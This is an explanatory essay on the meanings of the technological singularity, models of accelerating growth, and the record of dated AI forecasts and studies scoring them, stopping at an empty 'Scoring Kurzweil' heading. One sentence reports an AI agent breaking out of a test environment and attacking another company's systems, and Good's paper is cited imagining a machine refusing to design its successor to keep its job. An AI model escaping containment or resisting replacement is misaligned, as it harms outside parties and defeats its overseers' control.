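# Decades of singularity forecasts and the record of earlier transformative technologies

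## What the singularity means and which technologies it is compared with

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. The idea goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. The statistician I. J. Good, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later tied it to machines more intelligent than people, and most versions now concern artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 the heads of several technology companies announced that the singularity had begun, but others who follow the field disagree.

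Both camps appeal to history, usually to the same technologies: writing, the printed book, the telegraph, the telephone, radio, television, the computer and the internet. Whether those precedents count for or against a singularity depends a good deal on what the word means, and people have used it in several ways.

### Three claims under one name

*An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2010) lists nine meanings of "singularity" found in the literature. The main groups are accelerating change, an intelligence explosion and a prediction horizon. One of the nine, the moment when growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, is nearly the opposite of what most people mean by the word.

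Accelerating change is the most modest of these meanings, and it does not require a thinking machine. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who prefers a different meaning, summarises it fairly: people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, which is too little because each generation of technology helps to build the next. In a stronger version, the change also follows smooth curves, so a forecaster can predict roughly when a given technology will arrive.

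An intelligence explosion is a loop in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still. The argument is that all technology so far has come from human intelligence, so a technology that improves on human intelligence would improve the source of further technology. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction. The process accelerates if each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and dies down if it leads to fewer than one. The computer scientist Toby Walsh gives an example of the second outcome in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). Each generation of a machine gains half as much ability as the generation before, so the machine can keep improving itself forever without exceeding twice its original ability.

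The prediction horizon is a claim about knowledge. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described "a point where our models must be discarded", and wrote that science-fiction authors already felt "an opaque wall across the future". Yudkowsky calls this meaning the event horizon, the name for the boundary around a black hole past which an outside observer sees nothing. The usual argument for it runs through chess. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue, and so to know what a superhuman mind will do you would have to be at least as clever. That seems too strong to me as a general rule of forecasting, since

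 the same weak player who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can safely bet on Deep Blue to win. Vinge (2005) put the point more mildly: what follows the singularity is "intrinsically less knowable" than what followed earlier advances.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the three claims support one another in their mild forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, someone might extend today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. If the strong prediction horizon is right, nobody can make that forecast, and if the strong intelligence explosion is right, the forecast is much too slow because the machines would by then determine how fast chips improve.

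So a forecast of "the singularity" can fail in one sense and succeed in another. If computers got cheaper at a steady rate for fifty years while people still did all the design work, the forecast of accelerating change would come true without an intelligence explosion. Vinge considered a future like this, called it "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and did not count it as a singularity. Walsh (2016) expected superhuman machines within a few decades, but no intelligence explosion. Many forecasts give a date only for human-level AI, meaning a machine that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and such a forecast could be right to the year without any singularity following. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, expects superhuman intelligence but not much of a horizon, because he thinks people can already say meaningful things about life afterward.

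Whether the singularity has begun depends on how the term is defined. In 2026, the payments company Stripe told its investors that the singularity had begun on January 1. TechSpot (2026) remarked that Stripe was presumably using another definition, and the letter to investors confirms this. In the letter, quoted mockingly in the newsletter essay *The silicon god delusion*, Stripe said it had seen "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as a jump in the number of new firms, which amounts only to accelerating change.

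Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Days earlier, an agent running on OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked another company's systems. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, responded in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that a singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, and that the agent had been pursuing a task people gave it. Altman could accept this objection, because he does not use the term to mean a point beyond which forecasting is impossible. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) had already declared that "we are past the event horizon" while predicting that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

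Whether an intelligence explosion is under way is at least a question of fact. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that AI was doing a growing part of AI research, but that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure. It added that even a rapid explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies have to reorganise their work and governments have to acquire expertise. For years, therefore, the correct answer could depend on whether one looks at the laboratories or at daily life.

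Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, tried to identify what the different versions of the singularity have in common. It holds that every careful version combines acceleration, a break in history and superintelligence, meaning minds far beyond the human range. This is a useful test, and Stripe's version fails it. But it is still possible to accept some of these parts without the others. Eden cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies that the break would be any more important than earlier ones in the history of the cosmos.

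### Three shapes of growth

"Ever faster" is also ambiguous. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off.

Three example quantities each equal 1 in year 0. The exponential one doubles every ten years. The hyperbolic one follows the formula 100/(100 − t), where t is the year. The logistic one starts out doubling about every ten years but has a ceiling of 100.

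| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.9 |
| 50 | 32 | 2 | 24 |
| 75 | 181 | 4 | 65 |
| 87.5 | 431 | 8 | 81 |
| 100 | 1,024 | infinite | 91 |

The hyperbolic quantity takes 50 years to double, then 25, then 12.5. Each doubling takes half the time that remains, so an unlimited number of doublings fit before year 100, when the formula divides by zero. The quantity grows at 1% a year at the start, 2% once it has doubled and 4% once it has doubled again.

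For nearly the whole century, though, the hyperbola is the least striking column in the table, and it overtakes the exponential only about five weeks before the end. The sign of a hyperbola is therefore a doubling time that keeps falling, rather than a high level or a fast rate of growth.

Early in the table, the logistic column can be mistaken for the exponential one. In year 20 the logistic stands at 3.9 and the exponential at 4, and no real measurement of "technology" is precise enough to tell them apart. Logistic growth is fastest around year 66, at half the ceiling, and the slowdown becomes plain only afterwards. Sandberg suggests that knowledge might grow this way if there is a finite amount to discover about nature, because the remaining discoveries would get harder to find as they run out.

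What decides between the exponential and the hyperbola is how strongly growth feeds on itself. Sandberg writes the growth of knowledge X as

X′ = gX^φ

where X′ is the amount added per year, g is a constant and the exponent φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps in finding more. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is anything above 1, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. (The hyperbola in the table has φ = 2.) Some economists throw out models with φ above 1 for that very reason, since infinite knowledge is absurd. Sandberg thinks this is hasty. A formula can fit the present and the near future well and then stop applying, because something it leaves out gets in the way, and in that case the infinity is a warning that some change of regime lies ahead.

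Few people expect a literal infinity, and Walsh points out that many who speak of a singularity claim only exponential growth. Kurzweil says that growth rates "remain finite" and that the singularity is the period when the curve looks nearly vertical to people of today. He also argues that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially, which shortens doubling times but never reaches infinity. Altman describes "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind.

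This refutes the popular objection that the singularity is impossible because nothing physical becomes infinite. It also creates a problem for people who claim the growth is exponential. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so no year on it stands out. Anyone who dates an exponential singularity must have based the date on something else, such as a guess at when machines will overtake the human brain. Walsh adds that the curve's shape depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the value by a fixed factor, exponential growth becomes a straight line.

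### The list of earlier technologies and its two uses

The list that runs from writing to the internet consists of ways to record, send and process information. Economists who study technology and growth tend to use a different list, made up of general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) identifies these by three traits: many parts of the economy use them, they have plenty of room for improvement, and they make research more productive in the industries that use them. Its examples include the steam engine, the electric motor, semiconductors and computers. As electric motors improve, for instance, manufacturers have more to gain from inventing machines that run on them.

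The two lists overlap less than one might expect. The examples in the National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) include steam engines, the factory system, electricity, chemical engineering and the internet, but not the telegraph, the telephone, radio or television. People who ask how new media changed politics or reading are mostly looking at different cases from people who ask how inventions raised output.

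People draw two opposite lessons from the list of media. Some say that contemporaries called every technology on it revolutionary, yet ordinary life continued. Others say that the gaps between the technologies keep shrinking, so the next change should come sooner and be larger.

The historian Robert Darnton made both arguments in a 2008 essay in The New York Review of Books. He counted 4,300 years from writing to the codex (the book with pages, which replaced the scroll), 1,150 from the codex to movable type, 524 from movable type to the internet, nineteen from the internet to search engines and seven from search engines to Google's method of ranking results. He then took the first argument back, writing that lining up the facts this way had produced "an excessively dramatic conclusion" and that historians often play such tricks.

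That list seems to show acceleration because its entries get smaller as they approach the present, from writing to a feature of one company's product. The usual list shows no clear trend after the long wait between printing and the telegraph. Morse's telegraph line opened in 1844, followed by the telephone in 1876, radio in the mid-1890s, television in the mid-1920s, the electronic computer in the mid-1940s and the first network of the future internet in 1969. These gaps are all between about twenty and thirty-odd years. Even if the gaps were shrinking, the dates would show only that changes come more often, not that the next one will be larger.

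Darnton himself thinks that every age was an age of information, and that news and texts were always unstable. In Publishers Weekly's *On the Ropes* (2009), he added that new media seldom drive out old ones, "at least not in the short run". Manuscript publishing flourished long after Gutenberg, newspapers did not wipe out the book, and television did not destroy radio. But the survival of an old medium is a weak test of how much the new one changed society, since scribes could stay in business while printing transformed the world around them.

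Altman, who believes the singularity is under way, also uses the sceptics' argument that "life went on". He offers it as reassurance that, "if history is any guide", people will find new things to do and take up new tools quickly, as they did after the industrial revolution.

Both lessons rely on the list as a reference class, a set of past cases used to forecast a new one. That is reasonable for accelerating change, which is a claim about the pace of technology in general, but much less reasonable for an intelligence explosion. The printing press spread ideas and the computer sped up calculation, and both helped people invent things, but people still did the inventing. The list contains no earlier example of machines taking over that work. If they do not take it over, AI may be one more general-purpose technology, for which the list is a good guide.

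The list also omits predicted technologies that never arrived, so it can't show how often predictions of great change come true. Walsh quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker on some of these failed predictions, including domed cities, jet-pack commuting and nuclear-powered cars.

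## The dated forecasts and the reasoning behind them

The American historian Henry Adams made some of the earliest dated forecasts of this kind, though he did not have thinking machines in mind. In a chapter of *The Education of Henry Adams* headed 1904, he estimated that the world's coal output had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900, and that each ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. He thought that at that rate any American who lived to 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

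In *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams calculated that human thought would reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He divided history into phases and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A mechanical phase of 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, would then be followed by an electrical phase of about seventeen years and a last phase of about four. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, thought would reach its limit in 2025.

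The coal figures don't support any of this. Coal use that doubles every ten years grows exponentially, and exponential growth has no special year. The end date therefore comes entirely from the square roots, which depend on the unit of time. If the 300 years were counted in months, the electrical phase would last five years rather than seventeen. By contrast, the physicist Heinz von Foerster, who in 1960 named November 2026, based his date on a curve fitted to world population.

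In the obituary *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, the mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about ever faster technical progress and an "essential singularity" "beyond which human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". The passage gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention intelligent machines. Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the political events leading to the Second World War were right, but that after the war he expected another calamity almost at once, which did not happen.

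### Simon, Minsky and the founders of AI

The people who founded AI as a field in the 1950s were the first to predict dates for thinking machines. In a 1957 talk, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. His best-known forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Sources disagree on whether this was due in 1980 or 1985, but it failed by both dates. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that collects failed AI predictions, dates the sentence to a 1965 book. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found it in a 1960 text.

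Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon had human-level AI in mind. In the same passage, Simon wrote that comparative advantage would decide who did which job. Machines would take the tasks where they beat people by the most, and people would keep the rest. He expected people to keep doing rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment and providing face-to-face services. But under comparative advantage, people can keep jobs that machines could also do, if the machines are worth more elsewhere. The context therefore softens Simon's forecast about employment but leaves his technical forecast about as bold as it sounds.

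Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A more extreme forecast that people often attribute to him is probably not his. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this, and Muehlhauser found enough plain errors in the article, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald", to take the denial seriously.

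These researchers gave few reasons for their dates. The histories that Muehlhauser read suggest two beliefs behind the optimism. One was that scientists would find out within a few years how people think. The other was that playing chess very well requires the core of human intellect, so a program that could do it would be most of the way to being good at everything. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, but it could only play chess.

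### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Simon and Minsky were forecasting machines that match people. I. J. Good asked what would happen after that. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in a few sentences that still form the core of the case for an intelligence explosion:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
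2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence "would be left far behind".

He concluded that people would never have to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He also considered that a machine might refuse to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and answered that it could keep adding equipment to itself.

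The third step follows from the first two, but the steps before and after it are harder to defend. An explosion also requires that the gains from each generation not shrink too fast, and Walsh's example of a machine that improves forever without doubling its ability shows that they can. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no argument for this.

Before any explosion can start, someone has to build the first ultraintelligent machine. B. V. Bowden, a British computer scientist, had said on television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, since there is an easier way to make human brains. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one "at double the cost". This guess matters because it turns every forecast of human-level AI into a forecast of an explosion soon afterward.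 The two dates could be decades apart if going from human level to far beyond it costs a thousand times as much.

The argument contains no date, and the dates Good gave changed over time. In texts that Muehlhauser collected, he guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. He reasoned then that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. In the 1965 paper he called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and in 1970 he gave the date as 1994, give or take ten years.

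### The hardware argument

Later forecasters wanted a firmer basis than guesswork, and most used the price of computing. The roboticist Hans Moravec developed this approach most fully. His 1998 paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robot-vision programs do a similar job.

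Moravec forecast that computers powerful enough to match the human brain would cost around $1,000 in the 2020s. He started from the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about one billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. He then extrapolated the fall in computing prices to get the forecast.

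He checked this estimate against Deep Blue, which by his reckoning had a thirtieth of the brain's computing power and played about as well as Kasparov. He wrote that Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is a weak check because nothing outside his calculation supports a thirtieth over a third or a thousandth.

An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power has a limited effect on the forecast date because the price of computing falls exponentially. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, a tenfold error moves the date by only five years. Moravec's own estimate rose from one trillion operations a second in 1974 to ten trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s. A very large error would still ruin the forecast. Vinge reported that a minority at a 1992 workshop thought single neurons might compute so much that the hardware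 of the day fell short by a factor of ten billion. At the same doubling time, closing that gap would take fifty years.

Moravec's price forecast held up well. Grace (2015) found hardware prices "pretty consistent" with his curve. By the early 2020s, graphics cards costing around $1,000 were rated at roughly 100 trillion operations a second for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use.

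This reasoning gives only a date when someone could afford a computer as powerful as a brain. Predicting an intelligent machine also requires assuming that enough computing power will produce one, or at least that the programs will follow soon after the hardware. Moravec stated a similar premise at the start of *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a preview of his book, where he claimed that "the growth of computing power" sets the pace for intelligent machines. His evidence was that programs had improved as researchers got faster computers. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary machines reached ten million instructions a second, and programs that could learn unusual typefaces appeared at 100 million. But reading letters is a narrow task, and people already knew what a correct answer looked like.

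Many of his contemporaries rejected the premise. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that even with ten billion circuit elements, nobody would have any idea how to wire them to imitate a brain. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, held that the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that the field lacked ideas. The Singularity Institute, which expected an intelligence explosion, called AI "primarily a software problem". Vinge expected the software to involve "lots of false starts", so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

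Without that premise, Moravec's forecast dates moved later over time. Moravec (2004) recounts them in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble the necessary power in about ten years. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978) predicted human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". By the end of the 1970s his estimate was twenty years. *Mind Children* (1988) put it forty years off, in 2028, and *Rise of the Robots* predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

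In 2004 Virginia Tech wired 1,100 Macintosh computers together for about six million dollars and measured more than ten trillion operations a second, Moravec's 1980s figure for the brain. There was still no human-level program. Moravec replied that he had raised his estimate tenfold by then, and that nobody would use a supercomputer to imitate one person when hiring a person is cheap. The second reply is good, but it changes the argument. Researchers now need brain-scale computers cheap enough to experiment on for years, so the hardware date becomes the earliest time to expect intelligent machines rather than the time they arrive.

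The premise looks better in 2026 than it did in 2004. The most capable AI systems are very large neural networks, and much of their improvement has come from training them with more computing power. That improvement also required new designs and an enormous amount of text, as the critics would have expected. Moravec foresaw part of this in 1998, when he wrote that "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own, would do the learning once and the robots would get copies of the results.

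### Dates that combine hardware and feedback

Good described a feedback loop but did not date it. Several later forecasters combined his loop with the hardware argument, which gives a date but involves no feedback.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff did it with equations. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, lets *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, counting machines as well as people, with the human community equal to 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, and *R* is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

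dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first line describes money buying artificial researchers, and buying more of them as computing gets cheaper. By the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. The constant *A* is 0.1733, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years as long as only the human community is at work. Together the two equations give

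dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once *c* is large, its square dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic, so the community reaches infinite size at a finite date for any positive amount of spending. With *R* at 0.1, this takes about eleven years. Ten times that spending shortens it to under five years, and a tenth of that spending lengthens it to about twenty-one.

Solomonoff based the starting date on prices. He guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to equal the human community, would cost $100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring this down to $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to *R* = 0.1 and leads to infinity in about 2036.

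Solomonoff noted that infinities in science usually mean the equations have broken down, so he forecast only that the community would become at least 100 times as productive. He treated software as a separate problem, because someone had to find a general theory of problem solving before this growth could start. He called that theory "the most critical bottleneck" and put it anywhere from one to fifty years away, so the 2036 date holds only if the theory came in time. The equations also leave out factories and laboratory experiments, which do not run faster just because there are more researchers.

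*Staring into the Singularity* (1996), which Yudkowsky wrote as a teenager, has the same omission. He assumed that computers double in speed every two years and that machines as capable as people take over the research. After two years the machines run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. He arrived at 2021 by comparing the trend in computer speed with an estimate of the brain's power. He has since told readers to treat his writing from that period as obsolete.

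Vinge also based his date on hardware progress. He wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave a range of dates because AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years. He listed four possible routes: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware. He expected runaway progress to follow, by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests an idea by letting animals live or die, while people can test it in their heads thousands of times faster. He argued that machines able to run such tests faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of other animals.

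The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. He treated hardware and software as separate questions, and hoped to develop the software by using neuroscience to learn how the brain organises itself.

Kurzweil gave much the same answer to the software question, which was brain scanning. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity by 2045. He counts a machine as human-level if it can pass for a person in a long conversation. According to the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*, he argues that computing was already growing exponentially before the computer chip, through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Each time one technology reached its limits, another replaced it, and he expects this to continue. His evidence for the trend includes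 a chart of milestones that goes back to the beginning of life.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) note in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that Kurzweil puts biological evolution, technology and computing into one category, and that people who group trends like this rarely justify the grouping. A trend in the price of calculation is solid evidence about that price, but it doesn't show whether intelligence belongs in the same category, which is the question the forecast was supposed to answer.

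In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the singularity because he estimated that the machine intelligence created in that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. No year stands out on an exponential curve, so the date depends on the multiple chosen. A multiple of a million would give an earlier year on the same curve.

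### Which forecasts have come due

Some of the forecasters appear more than once below, because they named more than one date.

| Status in December 2026 | Forecast | Event | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due and missed | Adams, 1909 | Human thought reaches its limit | 1921, or 2025 |
| | McCarthy, 1963 (a goal, as Moravec recalled it) | A fully intelligent machine | 1973 |
| | Simon, 1960 and 1965 | Machines capable of any human work | 1980 or 1985 |
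| | Moravec, 1978 | Human equivalence | About 1988 |
| | Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | A generation, so the 1990s |
| | Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | 2000 |
| | Yudkowsky, 1996 | Computers match the brain and the runaway starts | 2021 |
| Due and disputed | Vinge, 1993, in his abstract | The technological means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 |
| Not yet due | Moravec, 1988 | Human-level machines | 2028 |
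| | Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| | Vinge, 1993, in his text | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2030 |
| | Bostrom | Superhuman AI | About 2033 |
| | Solomonoff, 1985 | Machines far beyond the computer science community | About 2036, by his prices |
| | Kurzweil | The singularity | 2045 |
| | Moravec, later | Robot brains begin to rival people | 2050 |

Most of the clear misses are forecasts of human-level AI. Among the people who expected runaway growth in machine intelligence, only Good and Yudkowsky have clearly missed a date, and in both cases the machine that was supposed to start the process had not been built by then. The misses count against their timing but do not test Good's claim that such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion.

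Vinge appears under two headings because his essay contains two deadlines. The abstract gives thirty years for "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and Boys Who Cried AI counts the forecast as wrong because 2023 passed without superhuman intelligence. In the body of the essay, Vinge says he wants to be more specific and allows until 2030. Whether he missed even the 2023 deadline is debatable, since the AI systems of 2026 grew out of methods already in use in 2023, and people disagree about whether those systems lead to superhuman intelligence. The 2030 deadline is the fairer one to hold him to, and like both of Kurzweil's, it has not yet passed.

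The missed forecasts also look less mistaken in late 2026, when AI writes software, translates, converses about nearly anything and proves theorems that had defeated mathematicians. Minsky predicted in 1967 that "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", which is now close to true, about thirty years later than he expected.

Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" is still false, because that work includes plumbing and nursing. His less famous remarks about comparative advantage were more accurate. As he expected, people in 2026 still do rough manual work and jobs that depend on meeting someone face to face, while machines have moved quickly into office work. He was less accurate in expecting people to keep some non-routine problem solving.

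Good's forecast holds up best in the comparison, apart from its date. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large artificial neural network that would learn the meanings of words through reward and punishment, much as a child does, instead of having a programmer write them all down. He thought it would translate and perhaps "generate fine prose and poetry at high speed". He also thought its artificial neurons might communicate by tiny radio transmitters, which today's networks don't use. But his definition requires a machine that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity, which is very hard to meet while people at the AI laboratories still choose the research goals, as Axios reported.

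### Vinge's picture of a world without a singularity

Few forecasters describe in advance what they would expect to see if they were wrong. Vinge (2007) did so in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, a talk he gave fourteen years after his essay. He still called the singularity the most likely outcome for the near future, barring a catastrophe, but for the sake of planning he supposed that nobody ever works out how to write the software.

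In that case, Vinge thought, people would go on writing software by hand, and projects meant to exploit more powerful computers would fail on a growing scale, until no amount of money could hide the failures. In air traffic control, for example, human controllers occasionally let two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point at once. After enough failures, customers would stop paying for faster chips that they could not use, and manufacturers would slow down. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip, would then fail for lack of demand, even without a physical barrier. Data storage would be the last thing to stagnate, and the world would have superb entertainment and huge databases that nobody could properly exploit. Vinge called this the Age of Failed Dreams, and imagined elderly nerds asking "where's the Singularity?"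 in the care homes of 2040.

He sketched three longer-term futures that could follow it. One is a return to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, which he thought could end civilisation. Another is a golden age with a smaller, richer and longer-lived population. In the third, which he feared was much more plausible than the golden age, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He recommended self-sufficient settlements in space as the best hope of surviving any of them.

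The Age of Failed Dreams is a poor description of 2026. Machines now write a large share of new software, and companies are spending heavily on chips to run more of it. Vinge's main reason for expecting no singularity, that the software would never work, is therefore much weaker. But all of his symptoms follow from that one cause. The talk has no scenario in which the software works and there is still no singularity, as would happen if AI spread through the economy the way electric motors did, with people still deciding what to invent next.

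## Studies of the forecasts and of the people who made them

Famous forecasts are a poor guide to how well forecasters do in general, because people remember a forecast for being bold or for failing. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had compiled it by searching the literature since 1950.

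Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year with a 50% chance if the forecaster gave probabilities. If a forecaster dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

Armstrong and Sotala found that the predicted dates varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI was about twenty years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts (39%). They concluded that experts' dates looked just like non-experts'. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern.

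They had reasons to expect this. Psychologists who study expertise find that people develop good judgement when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait a lifetime for the answer. The authors also thought that people can predict progress fairly well when it takes only work and money, but not when it takes a new idea. Mathematicians, for example, seldom predict when someone will solve a major problem. The authors noted that many forecasts based on the price of computing assume no new idea is needed.

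### The spreadsheet error

In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The column the authors had used recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. It appeared 62 times, the same as the number of supposed experts. An expert who gave a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Brad Darrach, who wrote the Life article with the disputed Minsky quotation, counted as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec were in both groups.

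Sotala, in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed the error on a misunderstanding between the two authors. He argued that the broader conclusion still stood, because experts disagree widely, many past forecasts have failed, and the error doesn't affect research on the psychology of expertise. The preference for dates about twenty years away also holds, since it doesn't depend on the labels. Of all 95 predictions, 34 fell 16 to 25 years ahead. But the claim that experts do no better than laypeople no longer has evidence to support it, though nobody has shown that it is false.

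Armstrong then regrouped the data by the forecasters' occupations. Among people working directly on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly, human-level AI), 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. The groups are small, but the dates people predict do seem to vary with their expertise.

Grace's group, AI Impacts, also cleaned up the collection in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, removing duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person, and adding a few missing forecasts, which left 65. (MIRI is the later name of the Singularity Institute.) For forecasts made since 2000, the median predicted date was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers.

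Forecasts from before 2000 looked about as far ahead as later ones. If people keep saying "thirty years", the predicted date moves a year later every year, which suggests that they are learning little from new research. But this is a weak test because most of the 65 forecasts were made within twenty years of one another. The six from before 1980 all looked less than thirty years ahead.

### Why bold forecasts dominate the record

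In a 1972 poll, sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. The AI researcher Donald Michie published the answers in 1973. According to Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), 27% expected human-level computers within twenty years, 32% in twenty to fifty years, and 42% later than that.

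The poll's median forecast was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that this is a longer wait than in almost any survey since. The form seems to have had no option between twenty and fifty years, so some people may have rounded up. Even so, the poll covers several times as many people as all the other pre-1980 forecasts in the collection, and its respondents were much more cautious than Simon or Minsky. Most were still too optimistic, since 59% chose 2022 or earlier.

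The cautious majority published little on the subject. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level AI might come, and he suspects that the sceptics had less reason to write about it. Reporters also prefer a near date. People still quote the forecast of "three to eight years" printed in Life magazine, whereas McCarthy was saying in the 1970s that AI might take "five to 500 years", a range too wide for a good headline and almost impossible to prove wrong.

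The people who compiled the collection also biased it. Muehlhauser traced 46 of the 65 forecasts to the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and a series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. The compilers worked for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded. When AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, the survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later, although only about half of the individual comparisons showed a clear gap.

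Failed forecasts also look rash for a purely arithmetical reason. A forecast can fail only once its date has passed. A 1965 forecast for 2100 is not yet wrong, so it is missing from every list of failures.

### Scoring Kurzweil

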